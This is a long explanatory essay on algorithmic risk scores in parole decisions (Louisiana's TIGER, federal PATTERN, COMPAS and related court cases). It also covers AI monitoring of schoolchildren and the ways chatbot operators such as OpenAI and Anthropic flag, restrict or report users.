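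From 1933 Illinois employed sociologists to write a prediction for each man due for a parole hearing, which the parole board could ignore. The federal parole board relied on scores more heavily from the early 1970s. It looked up each prisoner's score and the seriousness of his crime in a table, which gave a normal range of months to serve. A bad score meant a longer stay, but the seriousness of the crime limited how much time it could add.

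These early scores dealt mostly with a prisoner's past. Psychologists later added "needs", meaning problems that treatment might change. Andrews and Bonta, who helped to devise the risk-need-responsivity model, produced a 54-item inventory covering drinking, friends and attitudes as well as criminal record. Staff can use it to choose a programme for someone, but an answer that helps them choose can also count against his release. If Daniel says he drinks when he is bored, a counsellor has a reason to offer him the alcohol programme and a parole board has a reason to keep him in prison. Once he realises this, he may stop telling the counsellor the truth.

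### How a score is built

To build a risk score, developers start with people who left prison years ago. They record what officials knew about each person at release, check who returned to prison, and estimate how strongly each fact is associated with returning. They usually use a regression, which estimates the weight of each fact while holding the others constant. The weights become points, and officials choose the cut-offs between low, moderate and high risk. For example, 45 of every 100 people with seven points may have returned to prison. Whether that rate is too high to release someone with the same score is a policy decision, even if the prisoner receives it as a computer printout.

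Suppose a tool gives three points for a first arrest before the age of eighteen, two for never having held a steady job and two for being under thirty. A score of four or less counts as low risk. Daniel is 23, had his first arrest at fifteen and has never held a steady job, so he scores seven. His arrest is a fixed factor, since nothing he does now can remove it. Turning thirty will lower his score to five, which still isn't low. But if the tool also takes off two points for finishing a course and one for a year without a fight, he can reach four within a year.

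Officials can check fixed factors against court records, and prisoners can't fake them, whereas Patuxent's inmates learned to perform for their therapists. If a tool had given credit for courses, an IPP prisoner waiting for one would have kept his high score because of a staffing shortage. Even if prisoners who take courses reoffend less, they may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. But a score made up only of fixed factors can't change when a prisoner reforms, so it is an odd way to decide whether someone has reformed.

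### The case for using a formula

Parole boards aren't good at prediction either. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with a formula. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with little difference in the rest. One reason is that a formula gives the same weight to the same fact every time.

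In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus estimated that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without more arrests if it had chosen people by predicted risk. The estimate relies on predictions of how prisoners whom the board refused would have behaved outside, which nobody could observe. Still, it suggests that using a score could free many people whom a cautious board refuses.

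Risk scores don't always predict much better than people do. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use. A later study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people did worse than algorithms when they weren't told after each case whether they had been right. Parole boards are in that position or a worse one because, like Patuxent's staff, they never see how the people they keep in prison would have behaved outside.

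The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started the modern debate in 1954, also described the best reason to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl thought such cases were rare, and experts who look for them tend to find too many. A sensible parole system would therefore let people present decisive facts that the score leaves out, and require a board that departs from the score to name the fact that justified doing so.

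### TIGER before and after 2024

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when Louisiana cancelled his parole hearing. He had served more than half of a twenty-year sentence for drug offences, had a clean disciplinary record, and had taken anger management classes and signed up for drug treatment. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with the local outlet Verite News, reported that a computerised tool called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners whom the tool rates as low risk can go before the parole board.

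Louisiana's corrections department and Louisiana State University (LSU) developed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with $1.75 million from a federal programme to reduce prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the highest-risk people a lot of counselling, therapy and job training.

It is only partly true that the state turned a treatment tool into something else, because Louisiana's parole statute, *RS 15:574.2*, had called for a plan by 2012 for a tool to guide both treatment and parole decisions. TIGER has had both uses since 2018, and LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) presented its use in parole as a success. TIGER's developers expected it to get people out of prison. The previous tool, based on thirteen questions, had rated most prisoners as medium risk, and Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created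 TIGER with Nordyke, said that under the old tool "almost no one got out". TIGER rated most prisoners as low risk.

Shihadeh's team built TIGER from fifteen years of records on more than 100,000 released prisoners. LSU put its accuracy at 80% or more, against 62% for the older tool, but didn't explain exactly what it meant by accuracy. Suppose 400 of 1,000 prisoners would return to prison, close to the state's actual rate, and the tool is right about 80% of them and 80% of the others. It would flag 320 people who would return and 120 who would not, so more than a quarter of those flagged would be false positives. That may be acceptable if the people flagged get job training, but it is much harder to accept if they lose a hearing.

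Most of the factors that ProPublica listed are fixed, including age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. None of them reflects what a prisoner has done to reform. Alexander had broken parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. Three decades later, this breach of rules meant to help him still counted as evidence that he was dangerous.

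The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that such factors also disadvantage poor and Black prisoners, who have had fewer chances of steady work and more contact with the police. A tool can disadvantage a group even if its flags are equally reliable for everyone. Suppose police would rearrest 50 of 100 Black prisoners and 30 of 100 white prisoners, and 70% of the people the tool flags in each group would be rearrested. If it flags 50 Black prisoners, it wrongly flags 15 of the 50 who would not be rearrested, or 30%. If it flags 20 white prisoners, it wrongly flags six of 70, or 9%. The data may also contribute to the gap, because arrests depend partly on where police patrol.

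The law had mentioned a low-risk rating since at least the Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010), but before 2024 the rating mainly affected how many votes a prisoner needed. Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), a copy of the code at that time, required all three members of a panel to agree, but two votes were enough for a prisoner who met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) kept the wording about risk but rewrote the start of the paragraph, so that every prisoner now needs a unanimous vote and must also meet every condition, including the low-risk rating.

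The risk rating would have been easy to miss. The Louisiana House of Representatives' *Selected Legislation from the House Committee on Administration of Criminal Justice* (2024), a staff guide to the year's new laws, describes the unanimous vote and the longer clean record in its summary of this act but doesn't mention the rating.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record. In 2021 a board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong about him, his warden praised his work, and the panel voted unanimously to release him. The hearing served its purpose by letting the panel consider evidence that the score left out. Nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck. His success doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since many people with a moderate rating will succeed.

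### How much of the fall was due to the score

According to ProPublica, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some weren't eligible for parole anyway. ProPublica later used the parole board's data to compare the first two years under Governor Jeff Landry, who took office in January 2024 and signed the law, with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
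|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

The score can't explain all of the 673 lost paroles. If the board had held only 714 hearings but kept approving 48%, it would have paroled about 343 people, so fewer hearings would account for 515 of the lost paroles. If it had held all 1,785 hearings and approved 26%, it would have paroled about 463, and fewer hearings would account for only 278. The split depends on which change is calculated first, but either way the lower approval rate accounts for at least 158 of the lost paroles.

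The score reduces paroles by preventing hearings. If anything, it should have raised the approval rate, because it removed the riskier cases before the board saw them. The rate fell for other reasons. Landry appointed five of the seven members, and two of his appointees voted for parole in only about 21% of cases. Requiring a unanimous vote also matters a great deal. If each of three members would independently approve 70% of prisoners, the panel would release 78% if two votes were enough and 34% if all three were required. The actual difference is smaller because panel members read the same file and tend to agree.

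Hearings also fell for reasons unrelated to TIGER. Prisoners now need three years without a serious disciplinary offence instead of one, and must often wait longer to reapply. A 2017 law had made many more people eligible for parole, and most of them had already left. The board reported cancelling at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024. This is the clearest evidence of the score's own effect, but the figure is a minimum because it leaves out people who never got a hearing date. The end of parole for offences committed from August 2024 can't have had much effect yet, because few of those offenders would have been due for a hearing.

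The state defends itself partly by pointing to these other causes. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that people convicted of violent crimes made up about 43% of prisoners in 2012 and more than 55% in 2025, so the remaining cases are harder. It also shows that paroles rose from 71 in 2024 to 114 in 2025. The board argues that the legislature chose stricter rules on the public's behalf and wanted nobody released unless the whole panel agreed it was safe. But the board also claims that unanimity was previously required only for limited categories of cases, which conflicts with the 2020 code.

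Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said he wanted to stop hopeless applications from delaying deserving ones. Using a score to screen out weak cases is reasonable if a board is overwhelmed, but Louisiana's board wasn't, since the number of cases it heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

The board also says that about 23% of parolees return to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners, and credits its careful reviews and supervision. Critics of the law cite similar figures as evidence that parole prevents crime. Both sides overlook that the board releases the people it expects to succeed, the same selection effect that made Patuxent's 7% look better than it was.

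Many people whose scores bar them from parole will still leave prison early, because the law automatically grants credits for good behaviour. In 2025 the board began reviewing these people's risks and needs so that it could set suitable conditions for their release. Barring them from parole delays their release, which may protect the public because people commit fewer crimes as they age. But it also means that the state doesn't hold a hearing on whether the people it considers most dangerous have changed.

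The long-term effect on the prison population is uncertain. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), writing in ProPublica, cite a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the population by 2034. It grew by only about 1,700 in Landry's first two years, and the forecast covers far more than the risk score.

Louisiana's law also loses most of the benefits of using scores. A formula could have made release more consistent, but the law uses the score only to rule prisoners out, so someone with a low rating still has to persuade every member of a panel chosen at random. Ray Soileau, who was in prison for punching his mother and fighting the police, got a hearing in 2025, so he had presumably received a low rating. His mother and the local assistant police chief asked for his release, and four of the five panel members agreed. The fifth thought he was a danger to his family, so he has to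 wait five years to try again.

### Scores that a prisoner can lower

PATTERN, the federal prison system's risk tool, scores age and criminal history, but prisoners can lower their total by completing courses and keeping a clean disciplinary record. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, which rewards prisoners for taking part in programmes.

An eligible prisoner earns ten days of credit for every thirty days in approved activities, or fifteen if he has kept a low or minimum risk rating over two assessments. Over twelve thirty-day periods, the fifteen-day rate adds sixty days. Credits can bring an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement, or up to a year's earlier release under supervision. People with higher ratings also earn credits, but they normally can't use them until their rating falls or a warden approves an exception. PATTERN can therefore block early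 release too, though prisoners have a reason to lower their ratings and a warden can make an exception.

A Justice Department review in 2021 found that PATTERN overestimated the general reoffending of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones. Prisoners may also struggle to enforce the credits in court. According to Law360's *William Maxwell, Petitioner v. Albert Thomas, III, Warden* (2025), the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether prisoners can seek early release under the act through habeas petitions, the traditional way to challenge unlawful detention.

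Michigan plans to score prisoners for a different purpose, to help set their security levels. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) describes a pilot due to start on 1 December 2026 in some of the state's men's prisons. The tool would use data that update continuously instead of at scheduled reviews. Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, helped develop it. The state hasn't said how much AI the tool uses or whether staff can overrule it.

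Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate but haven't explained the figure. Suppose 20 of every 100 prisoners the current system classes as dangerous go on to attack someone. If the new system raises that to 26, it is 30% more accurate but still wrong about the other 74. Up-to-date data should at least let a man's rating improve when his behaviour does. But prisoners at higher security levels have less access to job training and college courses, so a mistaken rating could keep someone from achieving what a parole board later looks for.

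### Challenging a score in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court reviewed a six-year prison sentence for a man who had pleaded guilty to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had mentioned his high COMPAS risk score. Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its calculation secret, and that the judge had relied on a statistic about other people instead of judging him as an individual.

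The court ruled against Loomis, saying that he could check the answers and public records behind his score and that the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. But it also held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. One warning was that COMPAS was developed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. A judge may therefore consider the score if he says it didn't decide the case, which is hard to verify. Louisiana's law would fail even that test, because the score alone decides eligibility for parole. But *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts, and it concerned sentencing, where people have stronger rights than when they ask for parole.

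In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that the prison service assessed him with five tools that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court rejected his constitutional claims but held that the service had broken a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The court didn't forbid the tools. The ruling is useful because it made the prison service responsible for validation research, which a prisoner can't do himself.

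No court seems to have ruled on Louisiana's bar, and the nearest case comes from Tennessee. In *Thomas, et al. v. Montgomery, et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a tool called STRONG-R. The procedure required the court to assume that the prisoners' allegations were true. Carvin Thomas said his results falsely recorded that he had been in a mental asylum and had recently become addicted to drugs. When he asked for a retest, a counsellor warned him that things might get "worse". Terrell Lawrence's rating went from low to high, back to low and then to moderate, although he said nothing had changed. The board advised him to complete a course he had already finished.

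The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the scores were wrong. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, *Greenholtz*, prisoners have a right to due process in parole decisions only if the law requires the board to release people who meet certain conditions. Tennessee's law says the board "may" release them, so Thomas had no right to parole and the state didn't owe him a fair procedure in deciding whether to grant it. The prisoners asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Tennessee Board of Parole's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) urged it to refuse.

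Perversely, the more discretion a law gives a parole board, the less protection a prisoner has against its mistakes. Louisiana's 2024 act goes further than Tennessee's law. The board can withdraw a grant of parole for any reason until the prisoner has left, and he has no right to release before then. A due process claim there would probably fail for the same reason as Thomas's.

A prisoner who overcame this obstacle would face another. Alexander's best argument is that he should have been able to present facts the score omits, such as his failing sight and the classes he had taken. These facts are much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Under the *Mathews* test, a hearing confined to the score's arithmetic would catch clerical errors but not mistakes caused by leaving out such facts. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), however, the Supreme Court held that a person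 isn't entitled to a hearing on a fact that the law treats as irrelevant. Louisiana could reply that under its law only the rating matters. Alexander would therefore have to argue that the state may not make a prisoner's reform irrelevant to parole, which would challenge the content of the law as well as the procedure.

The most promising challenge rests not on due process but on the Constitution's ban on laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The legal scholar Sonja Starr told ProPublica that tying parole to a score prisoners can't improve appears to do this. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* reports that the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana allowed for the possibility that Texas had broken this rule by requiring more votes for parole. Louisiana's change is more drastic for a man like Alexander, who went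 from needing three votes to having no hearing. The state could answer that parole was never guaranteed, and Alexander would have to show a significant risk that the law will keep him in prison longer. Allen's release is some evidence of that risk.

### Would a rehabilitation rule have stopped TIGER?

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) gives governments guidance on AI in prisons and probation. It allows AI that contributes to rehabilitation, assists staff without replacing them, and helps carry out sentences and reduce reoffending. It isn't binding and doesn't apply to Louisiana, but it is a good test of whether a rule about purpose would have prevented the 2024 change there.

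A general requirement to serve rehabilitation probably wouldn't have prevented the 2024 change, which turned the TIGER score from one consideration among several in parole decisions into a veto. Prisons could still use TIGER to assign courses, so the tool as a whole would have had a rehabilitative purpose. The Louisiana board even says that the new rules reserve parole for people who can "clearly demonstrate rehabilitation", although rehabilitation doesn't affect the score. A rule against changing the tool's original purpose would have been stricter, but parole had been one of its purposes under the statute from the start.

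The recommendation's more specific provisions would have covered that. Under them, professionals, not an automated process, should make the decisions that follow from a risk assessment, and people should have access to human review and an effective way to complain when a decision affects their rights. Cancelling Alexander's hearing because of his rating breaks the first rule and leaves a reviewer little to examine. But a state could formally comply by having an official approve every cancellation. Tennessee's board members voted on each case, but according to the prisoners they simply treated a moderate or high score as a reason to refuse. Human review helps only if the reviewer must consider other evidence and has the power to reach a different result.

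Since February 2025, the European Union's binding AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Tools that use other evidence to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk. Their providers must test them, document how they work, control the quality of the data and design them so that a person can override the result. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before using them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

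Under the act, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That would help if a prison bought software for scheduling classes and then used it to predict reoffending. It would have done less about TIGER, which predicted reoffending from the start. A points table that officials drew up by hand, like Burgess's, could keep a man in prison just as effectively but might fall outside the act.

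Any such rule also has to bind the legislature. Louisiana's legislators, not its engineers or parole board, turned TIGER into a veto by amending a statute, and they could have repealed an ordinary law about rehabilitative AI in the same bill. A constitutional limit or a treaty would be harder to remove. It could allow a score to help a prisoner get treatment or release but forbid using it as the only reason to refuse him a hearing. Louisiana's earlier law came close to this. A moderate rating meant that Alexander needed three votes instead of two, but he could still have told the panel what he had done in prison.

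## AI monitoring that triggers welfare interventions, 2018–2026

TIGER, Louisiana's parole tool, rates prisoners mostly on facts that are years old. Other software reads what a pupil typed this morning or measures how much alcohol a man on parole drank last night, and can alert someone within minutes. The schools, companies and probation services that use it usually describe the response as help. Most of the people they watch have committed no crime, so there is no offence to limit how severe the response can be.

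### From a pupil's laptop to the police

After a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state passed a school safety law and planned a large database on pupils. Schools across the country were already buying services that scanned what children wrote. An Education Week investigation (2019) found that much of what these services produced was "ambiguous, irrelevant, or ridiculous", although some was alarming.

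Demand for software that monitors pupils grew in the pandemic, when nearly every American child received a school laptop or tablet. Gaggle, one of several companies that sell it, now monitors about six million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how it works. An algorithm scans what pupils write and search for on school devices and accounts, day and night. When it finds possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. They alert the school if they think the problem might be serious, and telephone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases, when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child.

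The school then decides what to do. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases. A pupil who disputes an alert usually has to explain herself in the principal's office, and she may not have the evidence. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged pictures from a photography class for suspected nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' accounts. The students could show that the alert was false only because some had kept copies. Families can't always opt out. When a father in Owasso, Oklahoma, asked if his daughter could use her own laptop at school instead of a monitored one, the district refused.

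Alerts can lead to arrest. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that friends of a thirteen-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday, and police arrested her that same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and twenty days at another school. Under *Gault*, she had a right to a lawyer at the court hearing, but the ruling did not protect her during the night she spent in a cell.

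Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the software, which is supposed to catch problems before they become police matters. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A legislature can attach a severe penalty to the result of a product designed for early help, as Louisiana's did with TIGER.

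Officers in Polk County, Florida, told public meetings that their schools had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that these had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows involuntary mental health examinations of people who might harm themselves or others. The figures don't show how many of the children were in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging. In Allegheny County, hospitalisation appeared to harm adults whose cases were borderline, though children may respond differently.

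### The evidence that monitoring saves lives

School officials often say the software has saved lives. In Lawrence, they say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Vancouver's staff say alerts led them to children who would have struggled in silence. Bryan and Lurye also describe a pupil near Seattle, possibly a victim of trafficking, who deliberately typed messages asking for help, knowing that a staff member read the alerts.

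These accounts are good evidence that the software finds some children in trouble, but they can't show how many would have died without it, because most children who write about suicide don't go on to kill themselves. According to Bryan and Lurye, no independent research shows that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence, and a 2023 study by the RAND research institute found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. School officials told Bryan and Lurye that they didn't track how well the technology worked.

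Researchers could find out whether monitoring software prevents suicides by comparing districts that started using it in different years. They would need data from many districts. Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 pupils kill themselves each year. A single district of 10,000 pupils would average one death every two years, too few to tell whether its software helped. Among six million pupils there would be 300 deaths a year, and a 20% reduction would mean 60 fewer.

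They would also have to ask what else the money could have bought. Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three years, about what it would cost to employ one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, said that more alerts won't prevent more suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond to them.

The software also changes what children type. In Owasso, a girl stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. Patuxent's staff had the same trouble with men who expected their words to count against them. A monitoring system may therefore become less useful as pupils learn about it, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid it.

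Alerts can reveal things a child had good reason to keep private. They may have outed at least six pupils in Vancouver to school officials as gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff surveyed during the pilot had found it helpful.

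### Nine true alerts and a hundred false ones

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it screens for something rare. Suppose it screens a district's 10,000 pupils, ten of whom are at serious risk. If it detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other pupils, it produces nine true alerts and about a hundred false ones. It classifies about 99% of pupils correctly, but only about one alert in twelve concerns a child at serious risk.

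Whether this is acceptable depends on what the school does next. If a counsellor talks to each flagged pupil for half an hour, the district needs about 55 hours to reach nine children in serious danger. The other hundred may feel embarrassed, though a few will be glad someone asked, and most parents would probably accept that trade-off.

If the police respond to every alert from the software by taking the pupil for an involuntary examination, they will take a hundred children away from home unnecessarily. There are about eleven false alerts for each true one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a child in danger more than eleven times as much as it harms one who isn't. A conversation easily passes this test, and an involuntary examination might pass if it reliably saved lives, but nobody has shown that it does.

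The conversation also gives the school better information. Suppose the counsellor meets all 109 pupils and correctly clears 90 of the 100 who are safe, but wrongly reassures one of the nine at risk. That leaves 18 pupils, eight of whom are in serious danger. Calling parents or a doctor is much easier to justify for this group than for the original 109. A law that requires an immediate call to the police removes this step.

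The real figures are harder to interpret. In Lawrence, Lurye found that Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One real problem in every three alerts is much better than one in twelve, but officials were presumably counting problems much milder than a serious risk of death. In Vancouver, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, or 10% of enrolment. Many of them can't have been in serious danger, so the 1% in the example may be optimistic.

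Parents usually cannot find out their district's error rate because the companies keep it private. The Lawrence figures came out only through a public records request. After the false alarms there, the district adjusted the software's settings. Students also sued, arguing that the surveillance was unconstitutional.

### What ChatGPT's operator does with a worrying conversation

People also confide in chatbots, sometimes telling them things they have told nobody else. By August 2026, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, faced several lawsuits over young people who had been harmed or had died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* links ChatGPT to suicides by teenagers and adults, and to a killing by a man who believed his elderly mother was trying to poison him.

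These deaths are a strong reason for companies to act. A chatbot can respond to a suicidal teenager in the middle of the night, when no counsellor is awake, and its operator can recognise a pattern across weeks of conversations that no friend has seen. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes raise false alarms, but thought it better to alert a parent "than to stay silent". Whether that is right depends on the parent, because a false alarm does little harm if the parent is caring, while any alert to a violent parent might do a lot.

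OpenAI's mildest measure is advice, which people can ignore. ChatGPT gives people in distress crisis line numbers and suggests they talk to someone they trust. The company can also restrict a user's account or tell other people about the user. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff then read them in context.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | What the user can do about it |
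|---|---|---|---|
| Teen mode | An estimate that the user is under 18 | Software | Prove their age to Persona, an outside company |
| Ban | Breaking OpenAI's rules, for example by planning violence | Staff, after an automated flag | Appeal to OpenAI |
| Alert to a parent | Serious signs of self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or a ban over violence | Trained reviewers, though the process for bans may differ | Unlink the accounts, which OpenAI reports to the parent |
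| Alert to an adult's trusted contact | A serious concern about self-harm | Trained reviewers | Remove the contact at any time |
| Report to the police | An imminent and credible risk to others | Staff, after a deeper investigation | Answer the police or a court afterwards |

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause a user's account if this happens repeatedly.

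Teen mode requires the least evidence, which is appropriate because its consequences are the mildest. OpenAI treats people as under 18 when it isn't sure of their age, according to its *Building towards age prediction*. An adult whom the software misjudges loses some features and has to prove their age. This is annoying and means giving personal information to another company, but it is far less serious than a police visit.

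Alerts to parents are harder to contest. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent is told the general type of concern but isn't shown the conversation. This protects the teenager's privacy, but the parent can't check whether the alert is right. A girl writing a short story about self-harm would have to show her parents the conversation to prove the alert wrong. In a July 2026 update, OpenAI said that its alerts about violence were not intended to apply to fiction, gaming or general anger, though a reviewer can still misjudge what someone is writing.

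The trusted contact feature avoids much of this problem because adults choose whether to have a contact and who it will be. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers try to check each case within an hour. The user can withdraw at any time, one of the protections that *Knecht v. Gillman* gave to inmates undergoing aversion therapy. The feature doesn't protect people who never set up a contact, who may include those who are most alone.

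Monitoring systems also fail to send alerts when they should. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after teen mode started in August 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Adult accounts never switched to teen mode, even when the testers said they were thirteen. ChatGPT also failed to suggest crisis help in more than a quarter of the mental health tests where it should have.

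Test accounts may not resemble real teenagers' accounts, so the true rate of missed alerts could be lower. But a parent who expects an alert and doesn't get one may wrongly conclude that the child is fine. Making the software more sensitive would reduce this risk but give the reviewers more to read, and they may already have too much. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages.

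### When a company calls the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account whose owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and banned the account but hadn't told the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

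OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The company has also loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff will report them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under the new criteria.

The change is understandable, but a case like this shows only one kind of mistake, as Breeding's did in Maryland. OpenAI may also have dismissed many similar conversations with people who never hurt anyone, and no minister will summon the company about those. Looser criteria will flag more people like the attacker, but also more who were only angry.

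OpenAI reported more than 200 people or accounts to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It claims over a billion weekly users, or roughly five million for each report. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To judge the new criteria, readers would need to know how many reports led police to someone dangerous and how many to someone harmless.

One report to law enforcement seems to have been justified. In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed his messages to the local sheriff. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), citing USA Today, the woman had kept many threatening and abusive messages from him, and he had continued to contact her from numbers generated by apps. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including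 aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the court also ordered two years of electronic monitoring and that the man's lawyer said he didn't own the guns he had described.

The officers received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. That didn't matter much in his case, because the woman had her own evidence. But someone who wanted to argue that they were writing fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged them, would need the replies.

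This kind of report also has a different justification from an alert to a parent. OpenAI acted to protect the woman rather than to improve the man, so it didn't have to claim that calling the FBI was good for him. That makes the report closer to prevention than to coerced rehabilitation. The same justification wouldn't cover reporting someone who had threatened only himself.

When a government asks Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, about a user, the company requires valid legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, unless it believes there is an emergency that could cause imminent physical harm or death. But under a policy in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic may also share conversations on its own initiative, without a warrant. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that the company needs only a good-faith belief that sharing is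 reasonably necessary for a purpose such as preventing serious harm or detecting illegal activity.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reported that a Florida woman was facing a felony charge in October 2026 after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two reports by the company within six weeks and criticised it for not publishing its threshold for reporting. One report concerned an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive. Any company would report a credible threat against its staff, but a published threshold would let outsiders check whether Anthropic takes threats against strangers as seriously.

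Constitutional due process generally binds governments, not private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore read a conversation, judge it and report the user without notice or a hearing. The user's due process protections start when the police act, after they have received the company's accusation.

### Bracelets and check-ins on parole

Suppose Daniel, the invented burglar, gets parole on condition that he stops drinking. He wears an ankle bracelet that tests his sweat for alcohol every thirty minutes, and his parole officer can see the results on her phone. Ligthart, Meynen and Douglas describe one such device, SCRAM, in *Persuasive Technologies and the Right to Mental Liberty*. They also describe automated daily phone calls that ask people on probation or parole about their situations, record the answers and give immediate feedback. If authorised, the system can also send the results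 to an officer, and Daniel's honesty probably depends on whether it does.

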